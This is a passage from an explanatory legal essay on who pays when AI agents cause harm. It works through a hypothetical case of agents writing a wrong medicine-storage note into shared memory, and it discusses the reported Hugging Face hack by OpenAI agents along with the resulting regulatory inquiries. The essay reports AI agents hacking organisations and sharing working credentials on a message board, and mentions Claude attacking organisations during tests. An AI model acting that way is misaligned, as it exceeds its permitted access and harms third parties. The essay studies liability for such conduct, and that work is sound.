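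The records would also be scattered, with M holding the messages and each firm holding its own transcripts. The investigators could attribute 99 messages out of 100 because they had both the messages and the transcripts. If B had deleted its transcripts, Hugging Face might read every message from 38148c and still be unable to show which company had run it.

A claimant would have to prove breach separately against each firm. OpenAI has to answer for what its teams knew, even if one team failed to tell another. A warning that A received in May would be weak evidence of what C should have known in July. C might also have given its agent a harmless task and not known that the board existed.

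Causation would probably be the hardest issue. Firm A could say that its agent only asked for credentials, Firm B that its agent only found them, and Firm C that hundreds of other agents were ready to do what JAN183411 did. Counting messages would not settle this, because one post containing working credentials could matter more than a thousand offers of help. A firm whose agent read the board and left would have a good defence, though Hugging Face might ask why the agent had no way to raise an alarm. Hugging Face would have to build a case against each firm unless a court could treat the firms as partners or the whole group of agents as one responsible party.

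### Claims and official inquiries

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a lawsuit or settlement between Hugging Face and OpenAI, though they could have settled privately. In late July, The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reported that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had demanded the agents' complete execution records and $100 million worth of computing power, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither. A claimant would need those records as evidence. Delangue requested the computing power as help with cyber defence, not as an estimate of the loss.

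Delangue had said that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but negligence does not require intent to harm. A few days after making his demands he described "good conversations" with OpenAI, and Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, took him to be hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. That may change, because the chipmaker Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to a September report by Nusca (2026), *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra*. Selling a company does not normally extinguish its legal claims, but Nvidia would have a large say in whether to pursue them.

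Hugging Face also reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers the outcome uncertain under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which fits deliberate hacking better than the careless release of a system that hacks.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's summary of that article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), says each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI promised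 to "engage constructively". Since the inquiry concerns possible harm to consumers, the FTC may never decide what OpenAI owes to a company like Hugging Face.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. It included Anthropic because the company's Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. OpenAI might also argue that the attack happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

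A fine would not compensate Hugging Face, but an official finding that OpenAI had managed its risks badly could support a later civil claim, particularly if it came with OpenAI's unpublished internal documents.

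## Who is liable under ordinary law?

D has the best chance of recovering the $120,000 in the first version of the medicines case, in which the log traces the wrong temperature to A's agent. The claim depends on rules that courts already apply to careless warehouses and faulty refrigerators. Under those rules, D has a strong case against C and a weaker one against A. D would find it harder to recover from M unless M did more than store what others wrote.

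### Negligence

Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. The fullest guide to English law on the subject is the legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. It does not bind courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

The Taskforce sees no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence law to AI. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user of AI and the developer of a narrow-purpose application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable for uses it could not foresee. If A's agent runs on such a model, D should sue A rather than the model's developer. Whittaker's summary is an insider's account because Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the Taskforce's statement.

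D's simplest claim is against C, which was storing its medicines. English law treats a business that stores other people's goods for payment as a bailee, and a bailee that returns goods damaged has to prove that it took reasonable care. American law generally starts from a similar presumption. This helps D considerably, because it would otherwise have to prove that C was careless. C would need to explain why its agent changed the temperature of a cold store because of one note, without checking the label on the box. But C's storage terms may cap what it owes, or C may be bankrupt, and D would then need to find another defendant.

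It is harder to hold A liable, because it is unclear whether A owed D a duty. The physical damage to D's property helps D's case, since courts are much more reluctant to find a duty when the claimant has only lost money, as a pharmacy might if the spoiled delivery left it with nothing to sell. D must also show what A did wrong, because an incorrect note does not prove carelessness. Letting an agent write storage instructions without naming the form of the drug, or without linking to the supplier's sheet, could well count as careless. If A replies that C should have checked, the two firms will probably share the loss.

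The log shows who wrote the note, but C might still dispute that its agent would have behaved differently without it. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) reports the Taskforce's suggestion that experts can fill some gaps in the evidence by experiment. An expert could run C's agent a hundred times with the note and a hundred times without it. If the agent chose 20°C in 95 of the first set and two of the second, few judges would have much doubt that the note changed its behaviour. The experiment requires the rest of the agent's working context and the same version of the model, which the developer may have retired before the trial.

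A might also argue that its agent acted on its own, but this is unlikely to succeed in England. The Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm done by an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not raise the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed this rule, AB 316, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. The defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

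So in California, A could not excuse itself by saying that its agent decided to leave out the word "tablet". A could argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the omission, which would let it raise some of the same facts, and it could also blame C. The section creates no new claim, so D would still rely on the general duty to use ordinary care.

### Vicarious liability

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. The Taskforce rejects treating A's agent as an employee, although the agent does work that a clerk might otherwise do. A firm can be vicariously liable only for a person who is personally liable, and an AI system is not a legal person. But C would be vicariously liable for its warehouse manager if the manager carelessly told the agent to trust any note it found.

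Some duties have nearly the same effect as vicarious liability for a machine. A hospital has to treat its patients safely and cannot pass that duty to a supplier. If a diagnostic tool harms a patient, the hospital is likely to be liable even if it chose the tool carefully. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, add that the hospital could then seek a contribution from the tool's developer, and that such duties are rare. C's position is somewhat similar, because a bailee is generally liable for the conduct of the people to whom it entrusts the goods, but it is unsettled whether this extends to software.

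In the United States, the case for comparing AI agents to employees rests partly on incentives. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument, without fully endorsing it, that a company should not owe less for a mistake because it replaced an employee with an AI agent. But liability for another's acts traditionally depends on how much control the principal has, so a firm might reduce its liability by supervising its agents less.

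American law also makes principals liable for their own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A court could apply the same standard to A without treating software as an employee. For D, the issue is again negligence, which depends on what A's staff did or failed to do.

### Product liability and component parts

Under product liability, a manufacturer is generally liable for damage caused by a defect in its product, even if it was not careless. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers goods, and the Taskforce thinks software on its own is unlikely to qualify. A cold store with built-in AI would count as a product, but A's agent and M's memory probably would not. The Law Commission plans to review this. The Act also excludes damage to business property, so D could not use it even against the maker of the cold store.

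Nguyen and colleagues say that no American jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. Courts can still apply existing rules, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot app to proceed.

If an American court did treat M's memory as a product, M would probably argue that it supplied only a component. Under the usual American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a larger product and this made the larger product defective. M would not be liable merely because C connected a sound, general-purpose memory to a cold store. If M's engineers helped C design the connection and let unverified notes control the temperature, D would have a much better claim against M.

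### The EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further by treating software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so an agent that A put into service last summer would stay under the older rules.

The directive would do little for D. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers damage to natural persons, so a company cannot claim. It also excludes property used only for professional purposes. A wholesaler with $120,000 of spoiled medicines could not claim under it, but a patient who fell ill after a spoiled injection could.

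The patient would first have to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. If the manufacturer did not comply, the court would presume that the product was defective. It would also presume a defect if the patient showed that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

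Under the directive, the court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect. If the complexity of the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Disclosure is useful only if the records exist, so the patient gains little from it if M never logged which agents read the note.

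Identifying the defective product may be harder. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, which matches the Court of Justice's 2021 decision in *Krone*. In that case, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

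A's note looks more like the newspaper column. The patient would have a stronger claim by pointing to a fault in the software: that A's agent omits essential conditions, that M's search removes the author and date, or that C's agent acts on a note without checking it. A court judging whether a product is defective has to consider the product's ability to learn after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products connected to it. The maker of C's agent therefore could not defend itself just by showing that its software worked well until it read A's note.

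If several businesses are liable for the same damage, the patient can collect full compensation from any of them. A manufacturer does not owe less because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. A small firm that supplies a software component can agree with the main manufacturer that the manufacturer will not seek a contribution from it. That agreement affects only the two companies, so the patient can still collect from the small firm.

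M's liability depends on who connected its memory to the product. If the manufacturer of the cold store built the memory in or approved the connection, M and the manufacturer could both be liable for a defect in the memory. If C added the memory without the manufacturer's involvement, M alone would be liable, provided its memory counts as a product in its own right, according to the *EU product liability directive 101 chart*.

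D would have gained more from the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. It would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. Without the directive, D has to rely on the negligence law of the relevant member state.

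### When is the memory operator liable?

M did not write the note and may never have seen it. English and American law do not generally make one business liable for failing to stop another from causing harm. Courts make exceptions for a defendant who had control over the wrongdoer, took responsibility for protecting the victim or created the danger.

A company that only rents out storage space probably falls outside all of them. The claim against M grows stronger as M does more with the content. If M advertised the store as a source of checked instructions for medicines, it would be inviting firms to rely on it. If M's search function gave C's agent the sentence without the author or date, M would have removed a reason for caution. If M's summariser dropped the words "tablets only", M would have introduced the error itself.

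What M knew also matters. Suppose B had reported the wrong figure a week earlier and M had left it in place. The Taskforce thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's deliberate misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. Nobody meant any harm in D's case, but after B's report M would similarly have been warned and able to prevent the harm.

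M is not liable for carelessness that made no difference to the outcome. A rule that held back every medical instruction without a linked source would have stopped A's note. A filter for personal preferences, like the one Yang and colleagues tested, might have let it through, because "store at 20°C" looks like a fact.

In the United States, M could also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars claims that treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. M could argue that A provided the note. This argument is weaker if M's summariser wrote the sentence, since M would then have helped create it, or if D complains about M's own design. No court appears to have decided how section 230 applies to a memory that agents share.

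### One loss and several payers

Suppose a court finds A, C and M all careless. A's writing the note, C's failure to check it and M's failure to hold it back could each be a but-for cause of the same loss. The damage is also indivisible, because nobody can tell which boxes A spoiled and which C spoiled. English law then makes the three jointly and severally liable, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 governs what they can claim from one another.

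If the court assigns 50% of the responsibility to C, 30% to A and 20% to M, and C is bankrupt, A and M have to cover C's $60,000. Most of the American courts and statutes that Nguyen and colleagues cite divide a missing share in proportion to the remaining ones, so A would pay $72,000 in total and M $48,000.

Liability is different if the damage can be divided. If A's note had spoiled one shipment and a later failure by M had spoiled another, each firm would normally pay only for the loss it caused.

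The Taskforce also endorses a rule that when several careless parties contribute to one harm and none is a but-for cause, it may be enough that a defendant materially contributed to the damage. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe the Taskforce's example, in which two plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, discharge equal amounts of waste and together push a river's pollution above a threshold. As they describe it, the rule is hardly needed in this example, because if one plant's waste alone would have stayed below the threshold, each plant is already a but-for cause.

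If three plants each discharge five units of pollution and damage begins at ten, any two are enough to cause it, so no single plant is necessary or sufficient.

Lawyers describe the scope of the rule differently, and the difference affects the fourth version of the medicines case, in which either wrong note alone would have spoiled everything. Mishcon de Reya limits the rule to contributions that were neither necessary nor sufficient, which would exclude D. The law firm Mills & Reeve describes the rule as covering contributions to a harm that "would have occurred in any event", which would include D. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce itself has warned that "liability gaps" may emerge when claimants have to prove causation and an autonomous system made the decision.

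In the first version, D needs none of this. The log already shows the source, so D also does not need *Fairchild*, an asbestos case in which the House of Lords accepted proof that a breach had materially increased the risk, or the American rule of alternative liability.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

In many American cases a jury decides how much fault each party bears, and jurors may blame the machine even though it cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in a November 2026 study of 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, including a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data, for a total of 398 sets of verdicts.

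In the first round, participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In the last round, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and an on-screen calculator showed the result as they typed.

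Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one case. The AI was blamed in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues then examined who received that blame when the AI was no longer an option.

Three participants first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then reassigned the AI's share in different ways. One gave all of it to the deployer, whose share rose to 55%. Another increased the shares of the victim, deployer and user roughly in proportion. The third assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, which lowered the deployer's share. On a loss of $120,000, the increase from 10% to 25% would cost the victim an additional $18,000.

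If the deployer should take all the blame for its AI, jurors misplaced some of it in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%). They assigned that portion to the victim alone in 23 verdicts, the user alone in 31 and both in 17. But the 73% includes verdicts that increased the parties' shares of blame proportionally, which is a reasonable choice for a juror. When the researchers allowed for this, the figure fell to 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The lower figure is better evidence that jurors actually shift blame away from deployers.

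The last round tested whether jurors would adjust their percentages so that the victim gets paid when a rule has a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the threshold in the groups that learned such a rule, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they raised the chance of a verdict on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

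Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely apply joint and several liability to everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. Their finding that blame shifts to users supports this, since users often have less money than deployers. The evidence that jurors wouldn't exploit the rule is weaker. For the rule with the 51% threshold, the confidence interval reached almost 15 points. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51% and justified it with an assumption that wasn't in the case description. Participants also decided alone instead of deliberating with other jurors. The proposal cannot help when only the victim is blamed.

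None of the four cases involved a memory operator. D did nothing wrong, so the greater danger in the medicines case is that jurors would blame C, the firm closest to the damage, for a problem that began with A or M.

### Should firms pay without fault?

Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main rule for companies that develop general-purpose models. Other scholars prefer strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took reasonable care. Renee Henson would treat AI that causes catastrophic harm like other abnormally dangerous activities, and Gabriel Weil would add punitive damages for advanced systems.

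Suppose human review of every medical entry would cost M $50,000 a year and prevent one $120,000 loss every ten years, an expected saving of $12,000 a year. Under a common economic reading of negligence, M is not careless if it skips a precaution that costs more than it saves, so D bears the loss. Under strict liability, M still skips the review, because paying for the losses costs it only $12,000 a year on average. But because M has to pay, it may raise its prices or stop storing medical instructions.

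Supporters of strict liability want that effect. They can also cite Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court, who argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its customers. Ramakrishnan replies that risky activities can also benefit people who never pay for them. If M had to pay for all the harm it caused but received only part of the benefit, it might offer less of a useful service than would be best for society.

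The choice between negligence and strict liability depends partly on how well courts can judge reasonable care. For a shared memory, courts can consider precautions that engineers already know how to take, such as checking permissions, keeping authors' names and holding back risky entries. Courts have fewer known precautions to consider when a developer uses a new method to train a frontier model, so the case for strict liability looks stronger there.

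How to prove carelessness is also disputed, because the evidence usually sits inside the defendant's company. Ramakrishnan would let a claimant reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model clearly performs less safely than people can legitimately expect. Anat Lior, a law professor, similarly argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. A court could draw the same inference against C when a cold store warms refrigerated medicines to 20°C. A's note doesn't support that inference against A, because the figure was right for the tablets.

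Ramakrishnan also concedes that liability has a serious weakness as a way of controlling AI, because developers who fear lawsuits may avoid investigating or disclosing risks. He therefore calls for regulation before harm happens. M could likewise keep fewer records for fear of lawsuits.

American courts seem unlikely to adopt strict liability by themselves. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts would hesitate to do so if they regarded AI as socially useful, which leaves the decision to legislatures. The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety depends on making creators "liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent. In the same article, Weil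 warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, and that nobody might be liable for it.

Two bills from October 2026 would change this. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator would be liable if it knew its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The test for developers resembles negligence. It might help a company in Hugging Face's position but not D, since nobody hacked the cold store.

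Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is broader. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. D could then have a claim against the developer of the model behind A's agent, though not necessarily against A or M. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley's position also conflicts with that of much of his party and the White House.

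Another way to choose a defendant is to ask who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. A firm's ability to prevent harm depends on what it knows, such as the results of safety tests, and on its power to change how the system works. In D's case, C could have checked a label and M could have held back the entry, so both were well placed to prevent the harm. The developer of A's model may be the richest company involved, but it could not see M's store. If M is a small start-up that can't afford $120,000, the two questions have different answers.

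### Funds and compulsory insurance

Insurance can again link paying for harm to preventing it. The law could require every operator of a shared memory to carry a policy that pays outsiders first and then lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was at fault. Britain already does this for self-driving cars under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. M's insurer would pay D $120,000 and could then pursue A and C, with more money and expertise than D has.

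A no-fault fund goes further by paying victims without identifying anyone at fault. The United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries this way since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose. A similar levy on agent services could fund compensation for D even in the third version of the medicines case, where nobody can separate the contributions to M's summary. Somebody would still have to decide which losses qualify, since D would need to show that the shared memory spoiled the medicines rather than, say, a broken thermostat.

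The main objection to a fund is that it weakens the incentive to take care. Suppose ten memory operators, including M, share its costs equally. M stops checking entries, which saves it $30,000 a year but causes an extra $60,000 in expected losses. M's levy rises by only $6,000, so it gains $24,000 while the other nine pay the remaining $54,000. If M instead paid a premium based on its own risk, dropping the checks would raise that premium by about $60,000, so M would keep them.

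Premiums of that kind are hard to set. One faulty update to a popular model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, and insurers depend on most customers not claiming at the same time. Also, without records of who wrote and read the memory entries, an insurer cannot easily tell careful operators from careless ones and may have to charge them all the same premium.

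## Can all the suspects be held liable when only one did it?

In the second version of the medicines case, A's and B's agents each carelessly wrote a wrong note, and nobody knows which note C's agent used. If D cannot recover from C, it has to win against A or B. Both claims fail under the ordinary burden of proof, which requires a probability above 50%, because A and B are each exactly 50% likely to have caused the harm. Most American states allow an exception called alternative liability. When one of several careless defendants caused the harm and the victim cannot show which, each defendant must prove that it was not the cause.

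### The two hunters

The rule's leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Charles Summers was hunting quail with Harold Tice and a man named Simonson. Summers had walked up a hill, in plain view of the other two, when Tice flushed a quail that flew between them and Summers. Both men fired at it in Summers's direction from 75 yards away. One pellet struck his eye and another his upper lip. Both men were using 12-gauge shotguns loaded with the same size of shot, so no one could tell from the pellets which gun had fired them.

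The trial judge found both men negligent and gave judgment against both. On appeal, they argued that they had not acted together and that nobody had shown whose shot did the damage. Most of the damages were for the eye injury, and the pellet that caused it could have come from only one gun. Tice also relied on Simonson's alleged admissions that he fired it, but the trial judge evidently did not believe them.

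The appeal judges unanimously upheld the judgment. Both men had been careless toward Summers, and together they had left him needing to show which of them hit him. If one man could escape liability because Summers couldn't show this, so could the other. Each hunter therefore had to prove that his own shot did not cause the injury, or be liable for all the damage. The two could divide the damages between themselves. The judges added that defendants are ordinarily "in a far better position" to show who caused an injury, though that hardly applied to these two, who had fired identical shot at the same moment.

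Some earlier courts had reached the same result by treating careless hunters as acting in concert. The Californian judges thought this stretched the meaning of acting in concert, and relied instead on the unfairness of leaving the victim without compensation. Their reasoning suits D better, because A and B may never have heard of each other.

### What the victim has to prove

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements" of American law that courts often follow. Section 433B(3) of its second Restatement of Torts, from 1965, adopted the hunters' rule for cases where several people acted wrongfully and only one of them caused the harm. Section 28(b) of the proposed final draft of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005) covers cases where "one or more of them" caused it. The claimant has to sue all of these people and prove that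 each acted wrongfully and exposed the claimant to a risk of physical harm. The rule applies only if the claimant cannot reasonably be expected to prove which person caused the harm. If D could have identified that person from M's search log but never asked for it, D should not benefit from the rule.

In *Connecticut Interlocal Risk Management Agency v. Jackson* (2019), a Connecticut Supreme Court case, three teenagers each smoked about five cigarettes in an abandoned mill and tossed the burning butts onto the wooden floor. The mill burned down, along with a public sewage line in its basement. Experts blamed the cigarettes, but nobody could tell whose. The agency that had paid the town for the sewage line sued all three teenagers, and the court allowed the claim to proceed.

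The judges required proof that every defendant was careless and that the claimant had sued every possible wrongdoer, because otherwise the real cause might be somebody outside the case. The careless acts also had to be of the same character and happen at about the same time, so that they created the same risk. The judges thought it unreasonable to make defendants clear themselves unless there was a fairly high chance that any one of them had done the damage.

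The teenagers wanted more conditions, including proof that only one of them had started the fire and that they knew more about its cause than the claimant did. The Connecticut Supreme Court rejected both, warning that requiring defendants to have better information could encourage "wilful ignorance". Under that requirement, a firm could protect itself by keeping no record of what its agents write.

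Geistfeld, a law professor, says virtually all American jurisdictions accept alternative liability. Oregon's Supreme Court refused to adopt it in 1988 because it thought the legislature should decide on such a large change to the law of causation. English law has no general rule of this kind, and *Fairchild*, the asbestos case, comes closest.

### Related rules for patients, Canadian hunters and German defendants

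The hunters' rule helps the victim prove only causation, and the victim must still prove that every defendant was careless. The Supreme Court of California went further in *Ybarra v. Spangard*, decided four years before *Summers*. Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed and woke with a pain near his right shoulder that developed into paralysis. He sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, though he could not say who had hurt him or how. The trial judge dismissed the case before the defendants had to answer it.

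The appeal judges reversed that decision. An appendix operation does not ordinarily injure a healthy shoulder unless somebody is careless, and Ybarra had been unconscious while the people who might know what happened were awake. Everyone who had controlled his body or the equipment therefore had to explain their conduct. The second trial ended in judgment against all of them (*Ybarra v. Spangard*, California Court of Appeal, 1949).

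D handed its property to others and, like Ybarra, saw nothing of what happened next. But the doctors and nurses each had a duty toward a patient in their care, whereas A, B and M never had the medicines. *Ybarra* would thus help D most against C, which did have them, but D needs it least there because C, as a bailee, already has to prove that it took care. The judges also declined to say how far their reasoning might extend beyond unconscious patients.

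In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cook v. Lewis* (1951), two members of a hunting party fired at almost the same time, at different birds, and birdshot hit Robert Lewis in the face. The jury found that one of the two had shot him but could not say which, and it also found no negligence. The Court upheld an order for a new trial. According to a later judgment, excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, Justice Cartwright, for three of the five judges, did not consider the men joint wrongdoers merely because they hunted together. Both could still be liable if a jury found that both had been careless and could not tell which one had shot Lewis.

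Justice Rand reached that result because he thought a careless person who has also made it impossible for the victim to prove who caused the harm should have to prove that they didn't. A would be in that position if its agent wrote under a name that nobody could trace, or if A had deleted the agent's transcripts.

Germany has the rule in section 830 of its Civil Code, which makes each participant in a jointly committed wrong responsible for the damage. The same applies when nobody can establish which of several participants caused the damage. In that case they need not have had a common plan, but each must have acted wrongfully in a way that could have caused the damage, and one of them must actually have caused it. The victim can sue one participant for the full amount. But German courts have refused to apply the rule when one participant is already known to be liable for the whole loss.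 If they treated C as a participant, D's strong claim against C might defeat its claims against A and B.

### Two careless notes

D meets most of the American conditions. A and B were both careless, one of their notes spoiled the medicines, and D can sue both firms. Spoiled goods count as physical harm, as the burnt sewage line did. D must still show that A and B each owed D a duty, which the hunters' rule does not establish.

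Timing could be a problem for D, because the hunters fired within moments of each other, while A's agent may have written its note in March and B's in May. D's best reply is that the risk arose when C's agent searched the memory, which by then held both notes with the same wrong figure. Section 28(b) does not mention timing, so this argument should do better in a court that follows the newer Restatement closely than in one that follows the Connecticut judges.

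A could also argue that its note made no difference, because without it C's agent might well have found B's note and done the same damage. Tice had no such argument, since his pellets could not have hit anybody if he had held his fire. Courts generally reject A's kind of defence when the defendant's act actually did the harm. A person who shoots a man dead is still the killer even if the man had just swallowed a fatal dose of poison. Since A's note may have been the one that C's agent used, A should have to prove that it was not.

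If neither firm can do so, D can collect the full $120,000 from A or B, but not from both. If A pays and a court considers the two equally responsible, A can claim $60,000 from B. Connecticut has largely replaced joint and several liability with several liability, so each firm there would owe D $60,000. If B were bankrupt, D could ask the court to reallocate B's unpaid share to A.

A can avoid liability by showing that M's permissions hid A's note from C's agent, or that A's agent wrote the note after the search. An expert could also test C's agent with each note in turn. If the agent followed B's note but ignored A's, for example because it had no date, A would have a good defence. If there are only two suspects, evidence that clears A also implicates B, and D could then win against B on the ordinary burden of proof.

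### When a condition fails

Suppose that only A was careless. B's agent copied 20°C from the manufacturer's official sheet, which contained a misprint that no reasonable firm would have noticed. The chance that A's note caused the damage is still 50%, and A's conduct is as bad as before, but the rule no longer applies to A because B was careful. Delaware's highest court refused to apply the rule in a 2008 case about a road accident because the injured person had never claimed that both drivers were negligent.

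The evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore proposed a rule that would have avoided this result. In a passage that the Supreme Court of California quoted in *Summers*, he wrote that when either of two people may have been the sole cause of the harm, and the victim shows that one of them is culpable, that person must prove that the other was responsible. D could then recover from A without proving anything against B. Later statements of the rule are narrower, with good reason, because Wigmore's version might make A pay for damage that came entirely from an innocent misprint.

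D's claim will normally fail if a suspect is missing. Suppose M's records show a third wrong note, from an account that nobody can trace. If the three notes are equally likely to have caused the damage, there is a one in three chance that neither A nor B caused it. A known firm without money is a smaller problem, because the condition concerns who is before the court, not who can pay. Market-share liability was a response to missing defendants, but it divides the loss among those who remain.

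D therefore has a reason to sue everyone who could have written the note, but having to prove that each of them was careless discourages it from doing so. With 200 possible writers, it is almost impossible to sue them all and prove each one careless. Permission to write to the store does not make a firm careless, so D would have to show that each of the 200 firms had written a wrong note and how each had been careless.

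Even if D managed this, the chance that any particular firm's note caused the damage would be 0.5%. Making one firm pay $120,000 on that basis looks much harsher than making one of two hunters pay. Under several liability, each firm would owe $600, which is easier to defend but would not cover the cost of suing.

Even the three Connecticut teenagers could each have argued that, if only one of them started the fire, it was twice as likely to have been one of the other two. If that were enough to disprove causation, all three would escape liability, and the rule would work for no group larger than two. A defendant therefore needs evidence about its own act, not just about how many suspects there are. Courts have to limit the size of the group in another way. The Connecticut judges required a fairly high chance that each defendant caused the harm, which would probably exclude the 200 firms.

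### Merged notes

In the third version of the medicines case, M's summariser combined material from A, B and C into one wrong instruction. Alternative liability suits this case badly, and an example in the American Law Institute's draft shows why. Abby, a laboratory worker, falls ill after exposure to two solvents from different manufacturers, each containing a toxic chemical that makes her illness ten times more likely.

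If the chemicals cause the illness in different ways, so that probably only one of them caused it, each manufacturer has to prove that its chemical did not. If the chemicals work in exactly the same way and are interchangeable, both exposures count as causes. Abby then doesn't need a special rule about who did it, and the court only has to divide the liability. California makes a similar distinction. Alexi's *What is the burden shifting instruction in alternative causation cases?* quotes a 1997 asbestos judgment that separates cases where all the defendants contributed to the harm from cases where one defendant caused it and at least one other definitely did not.

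If M's summariser copied 20°C from a single entry and took only harmless wording from the others, there was one culprit, as with the hunters. If it wrote 20°C because several entries supported that figure, each of them could be a cause. D may be unable to prove which happened when nobody can separate the contributions. Section 28(b) could apply in either case, because it covers harm caused by "one or more" of the defendants, but D would have to prove that everyone who contributed had acted wrongfully, and a firm whose entry was correct had not.

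The summariser might also have made the mistake, even if all the entries were correct. D would then have to add M to the suspects and prove that M was careless too. A is unlikely to clear itself, because its words are in the summary whatever anyone finds out. Shifting the burden of proof makes sense when a defendant could in principle show that its bullet missed. Here it would often mean making every contributor pay.

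### One company with many agents

When one company runs every instance, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face attack, the victim rarely needs alternative liability. If A ran both agents and had set both up carelessly, A would be liable whichever agent wrote the note that caused the harm.

Which agent wrote the fatal note would matter if A had set up one carelessly and the other with proper care. A would then be liable only if the carelessly set-up agent wrote it, and D could again show only a 50% chance of that. Wigmore's proposal covered two acts by the same person as well as acts by two people, so A would have to prove that the other agent wrote the note. This seems fairer than his rule for separate firms, since A knows how it set up both agents and no other firm's innocent mistake is involved.

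### Does group liability bring out the truth?

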